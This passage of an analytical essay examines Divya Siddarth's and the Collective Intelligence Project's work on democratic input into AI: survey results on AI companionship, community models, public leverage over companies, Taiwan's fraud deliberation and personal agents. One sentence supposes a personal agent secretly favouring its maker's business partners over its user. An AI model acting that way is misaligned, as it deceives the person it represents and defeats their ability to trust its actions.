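At iWORD, Siddarth praised the ten-year process behind the kidney algorithm, which included independent experts, outside audits and deliberative panels. But she quoted a line usually attributed to Oscar Wilde, that the trouble with socialism is that it takes up too many evenings, and accepted that most decisions about AI can't go through such a slow process.

Fresh out of college, Siddarth wanted people to have direct control over their data, but within a month she realised that nobody wanted it, including her. She wanted a trustworthy intermediary instead. Her proposals therefore rely on delegates, samples of the public and tools that make participation quicker and easier. A Global Dialogues session takes 15 to 60 minutes, and Agnew argues that participation must be fast and easy.

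This largely answers the objection about evenings, but it weakens the claim that people will answer thoughtfully, which depended on their having time, and fifteen minutes isn't much. It also conflicts with Siddarth's description of success, in which someone in a far-flung corner of the earth could say they know what is going on with the technology around them and are involved in it. A panel of 1,000 people can't give that experience to billions of others, who would have to trust the panel, or an intermediary, to act for them. In her FAR.AI talk she said people should be able to audit such arrangements with little effort, but she has yet to say how to meet that requirement.

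### When people choose badly

On Computer Says Maybe, Siddarth conceded that people sometimes make decisions that are worse for them by their own standards. Companies build addictive products, and someone who can't afford a therapist has fewer good options. She still prefers to trust people's choices, and said this means "swallowing a lot of downsides". She would also try to improve the conditions for choosing by increasing competition between products, making it easier to switch, and giving people enough time and information to decide.

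Dunn wanted something closer to children's bowling, where barriers keep the ball out of the gutter. The two positions are compatible, since a ban on exploiting what people tell a chatbot would not restrict their use of it.

Siddarth's reply doesn't refute the objection. She thinks freedom is worth some bad decisions, which is plausible when the person deciding suffers most of the consequences. But rules for a shared model also affect people who voted against them or never voted. The reading list for her *Your Undivided Attention* interview includes Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy*, which argues that ill-informed voters wrong their fellow citizens by imposing bad decisions on them. To answer Brennan on shared rules, Siddarth needs to show that the public decides reasonably well, or that leaving the decision to others is more dangerous.

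### Where the public disagrees about relationships with AI

Siddarth told her FAR.AI audience that societies view relationships between humans and AI very differently. Her evidence comes from CIP's Global Dialogues, which recruits people through Prolific, an online survey panel, and gathers their views through Remesh, a platform for group deliberation.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines rounds from March, May and August 2025, each with about 1,000 participants. It reports that 42.8% used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week and 15% did so daily. In CIP's report on the whole year, 17% considered AI romantic partners acceptable and 11% would personally consider such a relationship. Agnew adds the condition "should AI become advanced enough" to the 11% figure, so those people may not want a romance with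 today's chatbots. The summary on FAR.AI's website says that 43% "would use" AI for emotional support and 25% accept romance with it, but in CIP's figures the 43% already use it this way and 17% accept romance.

CIP is too generous in describing its participants as a representative sample of the globe, since people who take online surveys probably use AI more than most. The sample of roughly 1,000 people from 70 countries also averages only about 15 per country.

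The small samples matter most for the claims about culture. CIP found its widest disagreement on AI's social impact on personal relationships, with agreement ranging from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. It doesn't say how many people took part in either region. In a region with eight participants, one person agreeing would produce 13% and seven would produce 88%. Larger surveys do find big differences between countries, though. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries and found that the share using language models for emotional support ranged from 20% to 59% by country.

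Siddarth also said that more religious people are "way more against" relationships with AI. CIP's published summaries don't break the answers down by religion. The nearest evidence in them is Agnew's report that people in Arabic-speaking regions categorically rejected the idea of AI consciousness while people in Southern Europe were open to it, but views on AI consciousness are different from views on relationships with AI. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that being religious predicted a more positive view of AI for emotional support. Siddarth's claim is therefore too broad, though she could still be right about romance or about countries outside the West.

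She concludes from these disagreements that different places should be able to have different policies, an arrangement she calls "federated value structures". CIP goes further and says that the variation "proves that top-down, universal AI governance will fail". The variation doesn't prove this, though it does suggest that a single rule on AI companions would displease many people. The same surveys found near-universal concern about children's emotional dependence, which is a reason to consider a common rule on that issue.

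### Community models and their limits

CIP's community models, which follow principles that a group has voted for, are a small working version of the federated idea. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* explains that groups write their constitutions with a web tool and that the method could work with any open-source model. One group might want its model never to advise calling the police, and another might want its model always to suggest alternatives to meat. CIP has worked with the Bhutan AI Society and with the Grandmother's Collective, which was interested in preserving wisdom across generations.

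Siddarth expects companies to build good personal assistants that follow an individual's preferences. She is less confident that anyone will do the same for communities, where somebody has to settle trade-offs between people. When a host of Computer Says Maybe asked whether former prisoners would want their conversations with a model to be private, Siddarth said they are. The members share control over how the model behaves but don't see each other's chats.

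A group can still make a rule that is bad for one of its members. People released after long imprisonment may have good reasons to avoid the police, but a member whose partner is threatening them might need to hear that calling the police is an option. A consensus threshold does much less to protect someone who agreed to the rule and later finds themselves in danger than someone who objected at the time of the vote.

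Siddarth's ultrasound example raises a harder problem, because a community of families who wanted to avoid having daughters might well vote for a constitution that lets its own model help them get around the law. She accepts that some matters "require higher levels of federation", and mentions oversight of where people's data goes and checks on models before release. She hasn't set out a general test for when a wider public may overrule a community's choice.

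## Why she says public input does not constrain power

A rule that a community or a wider public should decide does not make a company obey the decision. In her 2025 talk for FAR.AI, Siddarth told AI safety researchers that public input, the work CIP is best known for, does little to limit the power of the companies that receive it.

### Input without leverage

Siddarth said people now have power mainly by voting and by taking part in markets where, ideally, they know enough to choose well and nobody dominates them. AI could damage both, for example through misinformation, rigged elections or sellers who know far more than buyers. Or people could keep their say in elections and markets while the important decisions were made elsewhere. She mostly works on the first problem, because she thinks it would lead to the second.

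Siddarth gives democracy three functions: reconciling values, gathering information and constraining concentrated power. She thinks the last may matter most. Such a constraint is hard to set up in time because concentrated power can be very useful. A company that acts quickly without asking anyone may make excellent products, so people may not see that they need a way to stop it until it does something they object to, and by then it may be too late. She calls democracy a "fail safe" for this reason, though she admits that we don't know how strong the constraint should be or what form it should take.

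Siddarth said public input helps with values and information. Her examples were CIP's surveys on relationships with AI, its work on political bias, and its use of public input in Taiwan to help protect elections from Chinese disinformation. She said it helps much less with power because participants usually have no leverage: "All of these things we did voluntarily."

Suppose 90% of a public panel tells a company to stop its chatbot from flattering people, and flattery sells subscriptions. The company now knows what the public wants but still makes more money by ignoring the panel. If it does, the participants can complain, as they could have without the panel.

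The record of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) supports her view, since OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to do with the results. CIP has sometimes made the public's influence sound greater than it was. Its *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) says that the version of Claude released that March "was based on the constitution we created", but TIME reported that Anthropic had added one principle from the public's list.

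Public input can still help constrain power indirectly. A regulator or journalist can use published results against a company. Siddarth also hopes that reconciling values and gathering information will supply good reasons for constraints and ways to apply them, though someone other than the participants then has to apply those constraints.

### Tests built with Indian organisations

Siddarth used India to show how a lack of information and a lack of power go together. About a fifth of the world's people live there, but many models work badly for them, and they have no say in how companies build or release those models. She gave the example of language models undermining India's ultrasound restrictions, which she loosely described as a ban on scans at a certain stage. Indian law forbids using a scan to find out or reveal the sex of a fetus. She didn't explain how the models help people evade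 it.

This is mainly an information problem, and an Indian health worker could point it out in a few minutes. Once the developer knows, it has little reason not to fix the model. It has more reason to resist when the fix is expensive, such as making a model reliable in many languages for people who can pay very little. Because more information won't be enough in that case, Siddarth wants to connect the people testing models to power so that they aren't "shouting into the void".

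CIP's answer is to have local organisations and specialists write the tests, supplying realistic questions and saying what a good answer must contain. In its review of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project describes several Indian examples:

- The organisation SimPPL tested advice on reproductive and maternal health in three Indian languages, checking its accuracy, safety and use of language.
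- CIP and Karya are testing legal advice, looking for misleading or invented guidance, in a country with more than 50 million pending court cases.
- They planned a similar test of farming advice, covering voice conversations as well as text.
- In Samiksha, their larger project, paid workers have made more than 100,000 manual evaluations.

CIP says that its testing platform, Weval, turns the public's values "into leverage", but a low score is only more information until someone with power acts on it. The Indian government is the most promising candidate to do so, since CIP wants Samiksha to inform official decisions about which models are safe to use in public services. If a health ministry refused to buy a model that failed the maternal health test, the developer would have a financial reason to improve it.

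CIP also says that its 2025 evaluations influenced how developers tuned and released models, but it doesn't name a model that a company changed or held back. In the same review, it concedes that "usable leverage remains limited". Anthropic is a partner in the legal and farming projects, so CIP has direct access to one developer, but that developer is also helping to test the kind of product it sells.

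### "Step zero"

On Computer Says Maybe, Alix Dunn raised a more basic objection, which she called "step zero". Before anyone asked the public how a chatbot should behave, a few companies had gathered enormous resources, begun a huge expansion of data centres and put language models in front of almost everyone. As Dunn saw it, they had consulted only a few investors and left everyone else to react. TIME noted that building AI takes so much hardware, data and talent that only the richest technology companies, or startups partnered with them, are competing.

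If Dunn is right, a consultation can do harm even when the organisers run it honestly. They ask people to choose between versions of a product they never requested, and the company can then say it listened. The 2023 exercise with OpenAI is open to this criticism, because CIP's moderators removed a statement opposing any "dabbling in AI".

Siddarth called the point about power "essentially correct". She replied that CIP has to work within existing incentives, whether with companies or against them, and judge itself by whether it succeeds despite those incentives. She had given Democracy Technologies a similar reason for the 2023 exercises, saying that "we need to start with where the decisions are being made" while trying other routes too.

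This is a good reason to talk to companies, but cooperating with them can conflict with opposing them. CIP needed Anthropic's help to train a model on the public's constitution in 2023, and an organisation that needs such help has a reason to criticise gently.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has some protection against this. Democracy Technologies reports that CIP took no money from Anthropic or OpenAI for the exercises and kept editorial control of the consultations. On its funding page, CIP says it relies entirely on charitable donations and currently accepts no money from commercial partnerships or contracts. That policy still allows charitable grants from the industry, such as Google.org's. Editorial control protects only what CIP publishes, and the AI company still decides what to do about it.

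Dunn also worried about what companies would do with the intimate things people tell chatbots. An employer might use such data to work out which gig workers were desperate enough to accept lower pay. She thought the state would have to intervene within five years, and that community projects would fail without it. Siddarth agreed that government had to be involved, but still wanted public input into what private companies are building now. They still disagreed, mostly about how much that input is worth while companies can ignore it.

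### Making the results binding

Charley (2024) asked Siddarth in *Can we democratize AI?*, an episode of the Untangled podcast, whether participatory processes are good enough to bind companies. Charley also asked how she would design public participation if AI companies had to adopt the recommendations.

The 2023 exercises were not good enough to constrain power, given how the organisers chose the Anthropic panel and edited its statements. Siddarth told Democracy Technologies that CIP could have spent ten years designing a perfect process, but had chosen to run pilots that showed what was possible. She hoped public participation would eventually be "encouraged or mandatory", or part of fixed standards.

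Making the results binding would also change the process. A company that can ignore a panel has little reason to interfere with it. If the panel could delay a profitable product, the company would care a great deal about who sat on it, who wrote the questions and which experts spoke. The organisers would need rules to stop the company from interfering, and probably a way to appeal. The pilots didn't test any of this because nobody had much to lose.

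In its 2024 roadmap, CIP proposed more permanent arrangements. It suggested that AI companies set up stakeholder councils, citing Meta's Oversight Board and a permanent citizens' council in Belgium as models. Members would be chosen through some combination of broad sampling, volunteering and expertise. CIP also wanted the public to have input into the tests that determine whether a company releases a model at all, which would come closer to Dunn's step zero than choosing how the model behaves.

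In October 2024 the Collective Intelligence Project published *Shared Code*, a note for the companies building the most advanced models. *Shared Code* argued that the success of AI depends on public trust and that conventional corporate structures are poorly suited to such a technology. According to its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, the note recommends that companies experiment with giving stakeholders decision-making authority. A company might agree to this for the sake of its reputation, but its managers could usually withdraw that authority later unless the company's charter or the law prevented them.

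### Who would own public AI

Dunn's co-host, Georgia Iacovou, asked whether CIP's community projects could run on infrastructure that the communities or the public controlled. Siddarth replied that many layers of AI could become more public, including data centres, training data, applications and testing. She would like all of them to be public eventually. Each public layer makes the next one easier. For example, a university with access to public computers and data could train a model that a charity then adapts.

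This is her most direct answer to step zero, since it would give someone other than the companies the means to choose what gets built. She is also least sure of the details here. She doesn't want national governments to replace private companies as the only owners of large models. As an example, she pointed to Minitel, the French network of the 1980s, which she thinks failed because a separate national network couldn't match the value of one that connected everybody. She thinks governments must be able to evaluate and audit AI, but said she wasn't sure who should own the computers.

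She would prefer a layer that belongs to neither companies nor the state, like the shared protocols of the internet, but admits that people have little experience building one. Protocols are cheap to copy, whereas a data centre needs an owner who can keep paying for chips and electricity. Until that layer exists, she wants companies and governments to have enough independent power to check each other rather than collude. Her colleague Zarinah Agnew wanted legal and financial tools for turning a private innovation into a public good once it becomes important enough. Using such tools on an unwilling company would require a government prepared to confront it.

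### Taiwan's fraud deliberation

Taiwan had a government prepared to act. In their 2025 conversation on Possible, Siddarth and Audrey Tang described how the country dealt with fraudulent investment schemes. The organisers contacted people by text message, selected participants at random and held online discussions that AI helped to moderate. The citizens' solutions quickly became law. Siddarth told All Tech Is Human that CIP's assemblies in Taiwan "helped craft" legislation on deepfake scams.

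The participants in Taiwan could discuss the problem with each other, unlike the Anthropic panel. But the main difference was who received the results. OpenAI and Anthropic could each weigh the public's advice against their commercial interests. In Taiwan the advice went to a government that wanted to use it, and a company has to obey a law whether or not it agrees with the citizens who suggested it.

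This is the best example in Siddarth's interviews of public input leading to a real constraint. It still depended on the government's willingness to act. A government can ignore a citizens' panel almost as easily as a company can, though voters can later remove the government. Fraud was also an easy subject because hardly anyone defends it in public. A panel that wanted to slow data centre construction would probably meet much stronger opposition.

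On Possible, Siddarth listed buy-in, agency and good decisions as three goals of democracy. She did not list constraining concentrated power separately, but she did in her FAR.AI talk later that year. The difference may be due to Possible's audience, which is interested in the benefits of technology. It's also easier to leave power out when a government has already agreed to act.

### Personal agents

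At FAR.AI, Siddarth also proposed treating personal agents as "democratic infrastructure". A personal agent is an AI system that acts for someone, for instance by comparing prices or disputing a bill. She argued that if automated systems are going to make decisions about people, those people should have representatives that can take part. The agents would help people choose, negotiate and exit.

Agents could strengthen people as participants in markets, one of the two kinds of power she began with. If an insurer's software rejected a claim, the customer's agent could check the policy, dispute the rejection with the insurer's system and, if that failed, find a better insurer and handle the switch. Many people don't have time to do this themselves, and the insurer profits from that.

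She set three conditions. The first is *fidelity*, which means that the agent represents what the person wants. In an essay on agents, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) separates a person's immediate preferences from their goals and their values, and adds that an agent must ask before acting when appropriate and must resist manipulation. CIP has begun with a simpler test, which gives a language model a demographic profile and a survey question, asks it to predict how such people answered, and compares the prediction with the real figures. If 75% of a group agreed with a statement and the model predicted 50%, the model represents that group poorly. But an agent works for one person, and a model could predict a group's answers accurately and still be wrong about most of its members. The test also wouldn't catch an agent that secretly favoured its maker's business partners.

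*Auditability* means that people can check what an agent has done without much effort, since in Siddarth's experience they "don't love participating in stuff".

*Coordination* matters because the number of interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and a million can form about 500 billion. Siddarth calls this growth exponential. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, but the number of possible groups does grow exponentially, and ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more. CIP worries that small misunderstandings could build up as agents keep responding to each other.

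Personal agents would answer only part of Dunn's objection. They could help people get better terms from an insurer or a landlord. They would be less useful against AI companies, because they would probably run on one of those companies' models. People who could afford better agents might also get better deals. And people can't avoid the effects of a data centre next door, or the wider effects of a dangerous model that others use, by switching to another company.

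Agents could have more bargaining power if they coordinated. A company won't notice one customer canceling a $20 monthly subscription, but it would risk losing $240 million a year if a million agents threatened to cancel together unless it changed its privacy rules. Surveys can't provide that kind of power, but using it would require a rival service to switch to and agents that will act against their own makers. Siddarth said she wanted more research on coordination and did not describe how such bargaining would work.

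CIP's example of a representative agent has less to do with bargaining. In the example, a state plans to phase out petrol cars, and each citizen's agent forecasts how the change would affect that citizen's family. Legislators then see in detail what people would accept. This would be a much better opinion poll, but legislators could ignore it, as they can any poll.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wants AI agents to follow "democratic, fiduciary rules", which would require them to act in their user's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* warns that choices about agents' autonomy and accountability are already "being made by default". A fiduciary duty depends on enforcement, so rules for personal agents would also need a court or regulator with power over AI companies.

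### From 2022 to 2026

Siddarth was already concerned with power before the experiments. The Collective Intelligence Project's founding white paper combined finding out what people value with remaking the institutions that develop technology. At iWORD in 2022, she called for coalitions against monopoly and agreed with the writer Ted Chiang that many fears about technology are really fears about capitalism. She also suggested that some of the best policies for AI, such as a stronger social safety net, have nothing to do with AI. In *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, she refers to earlier work on requiring companies to evaluate their models for extreme risks and on making liability more concrete.

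In 2023 CIP focused on finding out what people value. By March 2024 it was writing that public input was "necessary but not sufficient", and that by 2030 institutions should be able to "actually compel action based on the public interest". Siddarth's FAR.AI talk was therefore consistent with CIP's existing position, though she was franker than in her earlier appearances about how little power CIP's best-known work gives the public.

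Her position on agents has changed more. In 2022 she already thought people would need to delegate decisions about their data, but to coalitions and other institutions. In its 2024 roadmap, CIP listed personal agents among its more radical ideas and urged people to be "incredibly cautious", since they could lose some of their agency through any delegation. By the end of 2025 she was recommending agents as a way to protect people's agency, though with conditions that address some of the same risks.

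In 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has mostly published more surveys and evaluations. It asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how AI could expand their democratic agency, and reported the results in August. This work adds to what companies and governments know about the public's wishes. At the end of 2025, CIP set the harder target of having several governments and AI companies use its surveys and tests by 2027 when deciding which models to release or buy.
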